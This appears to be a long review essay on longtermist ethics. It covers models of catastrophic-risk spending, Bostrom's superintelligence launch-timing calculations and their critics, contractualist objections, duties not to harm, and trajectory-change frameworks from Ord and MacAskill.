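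The other reason is that each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

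Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would be left for a longtermist government to remove. "Almost as much" could be true in percentage points and still leave a difference that is enormous to a strong longtermist. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, reducing the risk by another 0.01 percentage points is worth 10 billion lives. But they think no democracy would keep up a policy that raised taxes and cut pensions and medical care for such reductions in risk, so in practice the alternative to their proposal is today's spending.

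Longtermism would also change what the money buys. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe would do almost nothing for most living people, but it might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges as far as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. They think longtermists should try to persuade people to support this funding, and they cite a survey that suggests many could be persuaded. Without prompting, 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50 percent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 percent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

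On the figures that Shulman and Thornley use, AI is twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe, but a hundred times as likely to cause an existential one. A government that counts only the living should therefore also give nuclear war a larger share of the budget than a longtermist government would. They caution that even a nuclear war that humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes.

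### Would the living gain from a risky launch?

Cost-benefit analysis of this kind treats AI only as a danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers what existing people would lose if superintelligence never arrived. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

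In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it arrives safely. Suppose launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Expected remaining life is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The 40 years is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. It is probably a few years too low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Moderate errors in these figures hardly change the limit, which is still 96 percent with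 50 years left otherwise and 1,250 after success.

The result depends much more on whether success would really bring such long lives, how many people would get them, and whether they could get them in some other way:

| Assumption | Highest risk that still lengthens average life |
|---|---|
| Success gives everyone 1,400 years | 97% |
| Success gives everyone 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| Success gives 1,400 years to one person in ten, and the rest still get 40 | 77% |
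| Success gives 1,400 years to one person in a hundred, and the rest still get 40 | 25% |
| Success gives everyone 1,400 years, but ordinary medicine has an even chance of doing so anyway | 49% |

The first two rows are Bostrom's own cases, and the others use the same formula. All the limits are well above Ord's 10 percent. But the table compares launching immediately with never launching, and people could also wait until launching is safer.

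### How long is it worth waiting?

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. It is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The rate at which research reduces the risk is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. His formula gives these waiting times:

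| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when the risk starts high and research makes moderate progress. Fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, and very slow research isn't worth waiting for.

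However, the model's death rate is too high for a short wait. It turns an average of 40 years left into a rate of 2.5 percent a year, but most deaths come in old age. About 170,000 people now die each day, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the lower death rate lengthens the best wait from 9 years to about 20, and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years.

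The best launch date also differs a lot between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should want to wait for as long as the risk keeps falling, at least until she starts to age. An 85-year-old man, who has about a 10 percent chance of dying each year, would do better to launch once the risk was below about 50 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict, and thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally favour an earlier launch and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore bring the best date forward.

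### The fuller models and the advice on pausing

Bostrom finds that people who discount future years by 3 percent a year should usually wait longer before the launch, because the extra centuries count for less. If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, they should wait less, though a life a thousand times better makes little more difference than one twice as good. Most people also value a tenth extra century less than a first, and few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Allowing for these preferences favors more caution.

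Progress in medicine would also make it safer to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, found a related result using an earlier model of Jones's, in which AI brings rapid economic growth along with a risk of extinction. The case for accepting a high risk becomes weaker in that model if the economy can also grow without AI.

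The most important complication is that safety research may progress faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, which they could then test and use to help with the research. He suggests that progress might be very rapid for weeks or months after that, fast for another year or so, and then slower. In many of his cases, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

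He is wary of most ways of imposing a pause. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead to take extra precautions, and this pause would end on its own when the others caught up. A government ban might exempt the military or last too long, and a global ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He is more open to limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and allow inspections. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

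The advice is good only if developers can stop at the last moment. Bostrom himself says that competition limits how long a leading company can wait, and that current leads are a few months. If nobody could pause at that stage, moving quickly towards it would mean giving up the slower research beforehand for no benefit.

All of these models leave out people who don't yet exist. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves what he calls the impersonal perspective, which includes them, for future work. He used that perspective in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

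### Is the calculation a guide to action?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, regards this restriction as a way for Bostrom to argue for speed while being able to deny that he recommends it. Bostrom has since written, in reply to other critics, that he wouldn't endorse the stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a better view. It is normal for a philosopher to work out what one component implies. But Bostrom also calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence in his paper, without repeating the restriction in that sentence, so readers could easily take the analogy as his overall verdict.

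Häggström also thinks the models leave out much of what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects that most would laugh at the offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since the old worry about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents. But concern for relatives doesn't include the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

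Even a weak concern for future generations makes a large difference to when people would launch superintelligent AI. One commenter on the paper suggested considering people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In Bostrom's timing model, selfish people would launch after 9 years, when the risk was 32 percent, and could expect to live another 774 years. If they accepted 696 years instead, they could wait 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent. Bostrom points out that governments put little weight on people in the distant future. He may be right that his assumption is therefore closer to their behaviour than the impersonal one is, but in this example even a little weight halves the risk at launch.

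Another commenter compared two launches. The first has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest very long lives. Under the simplest model, the two are equally good, yet most people would find the second monstrous. If future generations count at all, the first is worse, because it will probably leave no one alive. Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the second launch, but they are also reasons to doubt that average life expectancy should determine whether the first goes ahead.

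Another assumption in the models is that a failed launch kills everyone, though it might instead leave people alive under a tyranny or in torment. Suppose a failed launch had a 1 in 10 chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good. The highest probability of misalignment that people could accept would then fall from 97 percent to 88 percent. But Bostrom points out that misaligned superintelligence might spare many people, which would raise that limit.

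Häggström's best objection is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because he thinks that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, though his own analogy to surgery makes it hard to avoid. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when the operation would probably lengthen her life, and launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy 20-year-olds who had good reason to wait.

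### Why nuclear weapons are different

People who defend nuclear deterrence also accept a risk of catastrophe for a benefit to the living. They argue that nuclear weapons make leaders too afraid to start another world war. A 5 percent chance per century of a war that kills five billion people comes to 250 million expected deaths. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of humanity, or about 250 million people at today's population. On these figures, if we count only the living, deterrence saves as many lives as it is expected to take if it prevents one war of that size per century. There has been no world war since 1945, but nobody knows whether there would have been one without nuclear weapons.

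At best, deterrence lets people live out the lives they would have had in peace. It can't make those lives 35 times longer, so a calculation like Bostrom's couldn't justify a 50 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war unless the alternative was almost as deadly. Many ways of reducing the nuclear risk, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, also leave deterrence in place.

Counting future generations weakens both arguments for accepting risk. Humanity recovered from the Second World War within a few decades and would probably recover from another war like it, but it might not recover from a nuclear war. Similarly, people who die waiting for superintelligence lose their own long lives, but their deaths don't prevent later generations from existing.

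### One's own far future

If people alive now might live for centuries, they could have strong selfish reasons to care about the far future. In *Prudential Longtermism*, another chapter of the 2025 collection, Gustafsson and Kosonen say that prudential longtermism is true of a person if our actions affect her expected wellbeing mainly through their effects in the far future. They appeal to a small chance that people will live that long through anti-ageing medicine or uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer. Person-affecting views, which give no weight to creating happy people, might then still support longtermism.

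The chance of a very long life doesn't have to be large. Suppose a woman would normally live another 40 years, but has a 5 percent chance of keeping the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give her another 1,400 years on average. About 93 percent of those 1,400 years would come more than a century from now. Her life expectancy therefore includes about 65 years in the far future, more than in the next hundred years. Uploading might allow much longer lives, and even a 1 percent chance of living 100,000 years amounts to 1,000 expected years.

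If a nuclear war stopped medical research for two centuries, nearly all its survivors would lose the chance of a very long life, even if humanity later recovered completely. For people alive now, Parfit's war that kills 99 percent would then be even closer to being as bad as extinction. The chance of a longer life also gives people more to lose from an AI takeover, but more to gain from a successful AI launch.

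Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument is less persuasive to someone who doubts that a mind in the year 50,000, with no memory of the present, would still be her, or who does not want to live that long. If the chance of a very long life is tiny, she also faces the same problem about small probabilities of enormous benefits as the longtermist who counts future people.

### Projects that outlast us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives people a reason to care about a future that none of them will live to see. In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, he imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which universal infertility kills no one but the last generation is growing old, much as in Schell's example of the sterilizing substance.

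Scheffler thinks most people would be horrified, and that many of their activities would come to seem pointless. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years would have little reason to continue. The same might be true of writing history, reforming a government or building a cathedral. Yet people carry on with these things confidently even though they know that they and everyone they love will die. Scheffler concludes that, in some ways, the survival of people who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own. The reviewer of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books found this sort of explanation missing.

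In replies printed in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that things such as music and friendship would still be worth having if no one came after us. Susan Wolf pointed out that humanity will die out eventually, and we don't usually think this makes our present projects pointless. It is then unclear why an earlier end should. Part of the answer may be that some projects, such as developing a cancer treatment, depend on people existing in a hundred years but not in a billion.

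If so, Scheffler's argument supports protecting the next few centuries much more strongly than it supports protecting a future of millions of years. It still gives living people a reason to prevent extinction, however many lives might follow, and it adds a harm that Bostrom's models leave out. If people believed that a launch planned for 2035 had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, some of what they do now might seem less worthwhile.

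An AI takeover that left people alive would threaten only some of these projects. The cancer scientist might be content for machines to finish her work. But permanent AI control would defeat a teacher's hope that her students' grandchildren would live in a better democracy, because they could never govern themselves.

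## Are we obliged to protect the far future at the expense of the present?

A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using his organs. Four more people would be alive, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. A woman may give a kidney to a stranger, but few people think she has to. So people aren't necessarily obliged to spend money on preventing an AI takeover rather than on bednets, even if doing so would do far more good.

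Consequentialists think we should always do whatever we expect to have the best results. Most other moral theories include constraints, which forbid some ways of bringing about good results, and prerogatives, which allow people to put their own lives and families first up to a point. Greaves and MacAskill therefore defend a second version of their view, deontic strong longtermism, which holds that in the most important decisions today, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

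### The argument from high stakes

Their argument has two premises:

1. We ought to choose an option close to the best when a very great deal is at stake, no serious constraint applies, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.

Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade people who aren't consequentialists. The first premise of their argument is compatible with the views that torture is always wrong and that a parent is always permitted to save her own child. It requires only that smaller considerations give way when enough is at stake. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and most people see this as a fault in his theory. In wartime, people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives.

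The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give away. A donor who has set aside $10,000 makes no greater sacrifice by sending it to AI safety instead of bednets. The premise is less clearly true when the question is how much to give in total, or how much a whole society should spend. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, rich societies are far below it.

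On their figures, $10,000 spent on bednets would save two or three children, who will die if the donor gives the money to AI safety instead. She violates no constraint against killing, since malaria would kill them, but the sacrifice is far greater for the children than for her.

Greaves and MacAskill claim that the stakes are high enough "at least" on their low and main estimates of the size of the future. The stakes are much lower for a pessimist who expects a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century. On her view, the cautious AI example is only about twice as good as bednets, an advantage far too small to be comparable to a wartime emergency.

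High stakes might also seem to justify atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill think the French Revolution's good long-term effects, if it had any, would not justify the guillotine, because constraints against such acts may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. The second reason could fail in an emergency. A government that believed a rival's AI project would end humanity within months might see no alternative to bombing the city where the project was based. The constraint against killing civilians would rule this out only if it held even when humanity's survival seemed to depend on breaking it.

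Another objection is that there are two ways in which "a very great deal is at stake". In Kant's example, one person will lose his life. In the longtermist's case, an enormous number of people would each gain a very slightly better chance of a good life. Some philosophers think such small gains create no duty, however many people receive them. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this view would excuse too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to vote, could barely change anyone else's prospects, yet at least some people in such positions have a duty to act. Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of these people, by acting, would give up a chance to save many identified lives.

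### What could one future person complain about?

*Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Emma Curran's chapter in the 2025 Oxford collection, develops this objection using contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an action is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and we compare their complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so a hundred people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

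Curran assumes that the same number of future people will exist whatever we do, and that they can complain just as living people can. These assumptions set aside the non-identity problem and make the longtermist's case easier. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 percent chance of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can't afford both. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but each person who takes it gains very little compared with what Arthur would gain from the treatment.

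We can measure such complaints in two ways. In an *ex ante* comparison, we consider each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. In an *ex post* comparison, we consider the deaths that might occur, whoever the victims turn out to be, and give each complaint less weight if our action was unlikely to prevent that death.

In the cautious AI example, a billion dollars lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Suppose the catastrophe would kill ten billion people two centuries from now, and that the money could instead save one person today for certain.

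| Way of deciding | What counts for the future people | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected lives | 100,000 lives, against 1 | The future people |
| Ex ante, one complaint at a time | Each gains a 1 in 100,000 chance of survival | The one person |
| Ex post, if each future person faces a separate risk | About 100,000 people will almost certainly live who would have died | The future people |
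| Ex post, if they all face the same risk | Everyone is saved or no one is, so each complaint loses 99.999% of its weight | The one person |

Adding up lives favours the future people whenever there are more than 100,000 of them. An ex ante contractualist would save the one person even if there were 10²⁴ future people. The final row fits AI takeover, because the system either goes out of control or doesn't. Curran concludes that contractualists of both kinds should usually help people now rather than spend on catastrophic risks.

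Bednets also give each child only a slightly better chance. GiveWell's Congo grant averts one death for about every 690 nets that people would not otherwise have had. If two people share a net, each person's chance of survival rises by about 1 in 1,400, roughly seventy times the increase in the AI example. More importantly, the children's risks are largely independent, so the nets will almost certainly save thousands of them, even though nobody can say which ones.

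Some philosophers allow smaller complaints to add up if they are close enough in strength to the largest one. On this view, many cases of paralysis might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. The view doesn't help the longtermist much, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is nowhere near as serious as certain death. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with scepticism about adding up claims in general, not just with Scanlon's theory.

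Marina Moreno, writing in the *Intergenerational Justice Review* special issue *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), starts from a more radical view, which comes from the philosopher John Taurek. He imagined six people who need a drug. Five could each survive on a fifth of the supply, but the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek asked for whom that would be better. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but there is no one for whom it is better that five people live rather than one.

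Moreno concludes that someone who rejects adding up in this way probably can't accept strong longtermism, because it matters how likely our action is to make a difference to anyone. She thinks the view favours the near and medium term instead. Greaves and MacAskill would reply that even people who reject the idea of a better outcome must explain why minor duties give way when the stakes are huge, and that their explanation will probably lead to similar conclusions. But Taurek could explain Kant's example by what the friend himself would lose, without adding anything up.

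### The city under the volcano

Curran recognizes that her argument may seem to count against contractualism rather than longtermism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them, but the same money could cure one man, Donald, of a fatal illness. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But contractualism favours Donald, because each person in the city faces only a 0.05 percent risk. Most people would expect a government to protect the city.

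The same reasoning could also weaken the case for protecting people alive now. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, their programme lowers each American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by about 1 in 1,800. An American denied that reduction would also have a weak complaint compared with Donald's. So contractualism favours people we can almost certainly save over people whose chances we can only slightly improve, regardless of when they live.

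One of Curran's replies is that we should judge whole programmes, not single projects. A country that prepares for every flood, earthquake and eruption will almost certainly save somebody. If each disaster had only a 0.05 percent chance of happening, it would take about 2,400 separate projects to have even a 70 percent chance of saving one city, but many real disasters are much more likely. In the AI example, a 70 percent chance of success would take about 120,000 separate billion-dollar projects, which together would cost roughly what the world produces in a year.

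She admits that this reply has problems. A useless project could pass the test by joining a successful programme. And a certain cure for Donald still takes priority over a 70 percent chance of saving a city, unless strong complaints can be added together.

Her other reply is that the chance of success can be small for different reasons. We know that earthquake-resistant buildings work, and over a long enough period there will probably be an earthquake. With catastrophes in the far future, we doubt whether anything we do now will help, and considering a longer period doesn't remove that doubt.

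On this test, some protection against nuclear war looks more like an earthquake-resistant building. In the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, Johannes Kattan cites a personal estimate by the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent each year. At that rate, the chance over a century is about 39 percent. If a food reserve would reliably keep people alive through a famine after such a war, an ex post contractualist could have a strong reason to build one, though mainly for the sake of people who will be alive fairly soon.

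### Caring less about people we can't imagine

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, another chapter of the collection, Stefan Riedener denies that we should care as much about people in a million years as about people today. He doesn't think distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then resumed, you would still have the same reason to buy your partner a birthday present. He also doesn't think our closer ties to the living are enough to justify caring less about the far future. You should care more about a friend than a stranger, but the lives of a quadrillion strangers would still outweigh almost anything.

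One of Riedener's own reasons is authenticity, which requires people to act on values they genuinely appreciate. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious, doesn't really understand the philosophy, and would much rather be dancing. Something is wrong with her life even if Zen is valuable. Riedener expects people in a million years to have kinds of friendship, art and virtue that we can't imagine and might not like. He invents "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. Someone who works to make such lives possible can't be moved by what makes them good, because she has no idea what that is.

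Riedener's other reason is meaning. In one example, Egan donates sperm to a clinic, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Riedener thinks Imani's life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because what is good about it reflects Djamila's character and care. A person who funds AI safety today has even less influence on what will be good about a life in the distant future than Egan has on what is good about Imani's.

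Riedener argues that morality can't require people to ignore concerns about the meaning of their own lives entirely, though such concerns may seem self-indulgent when so many other lives are at stake. He adds that acting on them needn't be selfish. His example is Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a talent for improving schools, who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her salary to help animals on Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics, it may be because she cares about Eritrean children.

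A longtermist could accept all this, give each distant person a hundred thousand times less weight, and still find that 10²⁴ of them outweigh everyone alive. Riedener answers that authenticity and meaning, unlike a discount rate, limit how much of our lives the far future can take over, however many people it contains. He also thinks we are far below that limit. In his main example, the United States should spend much more on AI safety, but should also help Ukraine for the sake of the Ukrainians. By December 2023 it had given Ukraine $68 billion. He cites estimates that the whole world was spending $10 million to $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI.

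This example points to a weakness in the argument. Authenticity and meaning matter to people's lives, but a finance ministry doesn't need its spending to be meaningful. The argument is also weaker for the next few centuries, when people will probably still have friends and music we would recognize. It is weaker for preventing misery too, since we know what agony is like. It therefore gives us less reason to neglect a future in which AI systems torment people than to neglect one full of good things we can't imagine.

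### Causing harm and failing to help

In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", also in the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, Charlotte Unruh denies that we have such a general duty and distinguishes causing harm from failing to provide a benefit. In *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, Unruh (2023) discusses the common view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

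Someone who accepts this can still have duties to later generations. Unruh argues in *On our special relationship with future generations* that we have special responsibilities to future people, unlike strangers in a distant galaxy, because we bring them into existence. Just as parents owe their children a decent start in life, we might owe later generations a habitable planet and a say in how they live, without owing it to anyone to create as many happy people as possible.

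The distinction between creating a danger and failing to protect people from one matters here because people create the risks of nuclear war and AI misalignment. A government that keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch creates a danger, as does a company that builds an AI system it may not be able to control, whereas a government that doesn't search for asteroids fails to protect people from a danger it didn't create. Governments and companies that create these risks could therefore have a duty to stop, or to take precautions, even if nobody has a duty to spend money on improving the far future.

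People can harm others without intending to. *On the prospects of longtermism*, a reply to MacAskill, argues that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so what people do for themselves and those close to them tends to have harmful side effects for others.

This duty can't forbid every action that might hurt someone, or nobody could drive a car. Mogensen and MacAskill raised a version of this problem in 2021, and Unruh discusses it in her 2023 article. Any ordinary trip will indirectly help some future people and harm others. If harms count for more than benefits, and we have no reason to expect more of one than the other, it seems that we should do as little as possible. We could avoid this conclusion by restricting the duty to dangers that people can foresee. It would then apply to AI developers and nuclear planners, who know what could go wrong, but not to a driver who can't foresee that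 her trip will lead to the birth of a tyrant.

AI developers often argue that if they stop, someone less careful will build the same system. A similar excuse from a burglar would be weak, because his victim could reasonably complain about him even if another burglar would have robbed the house. The developer's excuse is stronger if its work makes a catastrophe less likely overall, because the people at risk are then safer. But every company in a race can believe this about itself, even though they can't all be more careful than their rivals.

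The duty not to harm doesn't cover people whom extinction would prevent from existing, so it can't explain why extinction would be so much worse than a war that killed 99 percent of people. It applies more easily to a lasting bad future, in which people exist but their lives go badly. Most of them would owe their existence to whatever caused that future, but Greaves and MacAskill point out that the same is true of climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born, yet governments clearly ought to act.

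People alive now are the easiest to include, and very few of them have agreed to either risk. We accept the risk from other people's driving partly because it is small and partly because nearly all of us benefit from roads. A farmer in Nigeria has no vote in the United States or Russia but could starve after a war between them. He benefits from their deterrence only if it prevents wars that would have hurt him too. The benefits of AI might be shared more widely, but a healthy 20-year-old could still object to an early launch if waiting would have made it safer for her. The majority vote Häggström proposes wouldn't answer her objection, because a contractualist doesn't weigh the majority's combined gains against it.

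Comparing complaints one at a time therefore counts much more heavily against people who create a risk than against donors who could slightly reduce it. If a company's launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, each person's complaint against the company is 10,000 times as strong as her complaint against a society that refuses to spend the billion dollars in the AI example. A contractualist can allow that society to buy bednets instead and still forbid the launch.

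## Is it better to secure survival or to improve the future that follows?

A donor who wants to help people in the year 3000 could fund work that makes nuclear war or an AI takeover less likely, which would raise the chance that anyone is alive then. She could also try to make their lives better, for instance by improving the laws and values they will inherit. Longtermists have put most of their effort into survival, but some now think improving the future deserves about as much.

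### The future as the area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of the 2025 Oxford collection, compares the two by drawing the human future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at any moment is the value of everything going on then, such as people's total happiness minus their suffering. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the average height multiplied by the number of years humanity has left. An action is worth the area it adds. (This requires adding up value year by year, which makes sense on the total view but not on a view that averages over everyone who ever lives.)

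Ord defines four simple ways to change the curve:

- An advancement makes everything happen earlier by the same amount, for example a year.
- A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A gain makes every later year better by a fixed amount. Saving a species might do this for as long as the species lasts.
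- An enhancement makes every later year better by the same percentage, as wiser moral values might.

To see how these differ, suppose this year is worth 1 unit, the average future year 10 and the final year 11, and humanity lasts a million years. The whole future is then worth 10 million units. If the date of humanity's end stays the same, small changes add the following:

| Change | Units added | If the future is ten times longer | If future years are ten times better |
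|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year | 10 | 10 | about 110 |
| Speed-up of 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of survival 0.1% higher (say, from 80% to 80.08%) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Speed-ups, enhancements and reductions in existential risk are all worth more if the future is longer or better. The value of gains depends only on how long the future is, while the value of advancements depends only on how good it becomes. This is because moving everything forward by a year replaces one year like this one with an extra year like the last, however many years come between. In this example, a one-year advancement is worth the same as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the increase in safety would be much easier to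 achieve, since advancing all of human progress by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

Faster progress could also bring humanity's end closer, for example if the technology that destroys us arrived a year sooner. The speed-up would then remove a year like this one, losing about 10,000 units instead of adding 1,000. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that we know too little about how progress affects extinction to say that progress in general is good for the far future. He suggests advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as defensive technology before the weapons it defends against.

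The expected value of the future is the probability that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does, so the better choice is whichever raises its factor by the larger percentage. But an enhancement to that future has its full value only if it would never have happened otherwise. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought forward something that would have happened anyway. Preventing extinction clearly meets this condition, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

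### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that there is much more room to improve the future than to make survival more likely. The essay opens a series for Forethought, a research organization, and uses a simple model:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive.

"Surviving" here means getting through this century without anything that guarantees a future of almost no value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems that create nothing worthwhile. The second number is a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. In *Better Futures* (2025), which collects the essays, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill define that future as one so good that we have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better.

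In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve a tenth of the possible value, so the future's expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Achieving all the possible value, with the chance of survival still at 80 percent, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the share of value achieved from 10 percent to only 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

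Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society that most of us would call a utopia could still miss nearly all of what is possible, so a tenth could be right even for a future with no poverty or disease. One of their reasons is that several factors may multiply together to give the future its value. These might include how well people live, how many minds there are and how society treats them. If there were five factors, a civilization that got each one 60 percent right would reach only about 8 percent of the best possible value.

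But perfect safety adds more than perfect quality whenever the chance of surviving is lower than the fraction of possible value we would reach if we survived. If AI has a 95 percent chance of destroying us, and we would otherwise reach a tenth of the possible value, perfect safety adds 0.095 and perfect quality only 0.045. Safety could also add more if there is a limit on how valuable the future can be, since a long and fairly ordinary future might then come close to it. With an 80 percent chance of surviving and 90 percent of the possible value, perfect safety adds 0.18 and perfect quality 0.08.

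The figure of 36 also depends on the value of the best feasible future, which almost certainly won't happen. If that future turned out to be ten times better than we had thought, the future we expect would be worth 1 percent of it instead of 10 percent, and the ratio would jump from 36 to 396. But the future we expect would be no better or worse than before, and the benefits of any particular law or research project wouldn't change either. The ratio measures how far we are from the best future, but not how much closer anyone could bring us.

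### From the size of a problem to a priority

MacAskill accepts that size isn't enough. In *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures*, which the Effective Altruism Forum reposted in 2026, he and the economist Philip Trammell give rough guesses for three things:

- Scale: the value lost through poor quality is about 100 times the value lost through the risk of not surviving.
- Neglectedness: work on quality gets 10 to 100 times less effort.
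- Tractability: it is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on.

The last two roughly cancel out, which would make work on quality about a hundred times better than work on survival. But MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value, so he evidently puts little trust in the guesses.

Tractability is the weakest part of the case, as MacAskill himself says. The supplement argues that problems rarely differ enormously in tractability. If doubling the money spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, then for a problem ten times harder each doubling solves 1 percent, and solving a tenth takes about a thousand times the money. But if work on survival is typical, the supplement's own guess implies that work on quality is at least ten times harder than a typical problem. A thousand times a tiny budget may still be affordable, and AI safety also looked hopeless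 to many people, including MacAskill, before researchers built up the field.

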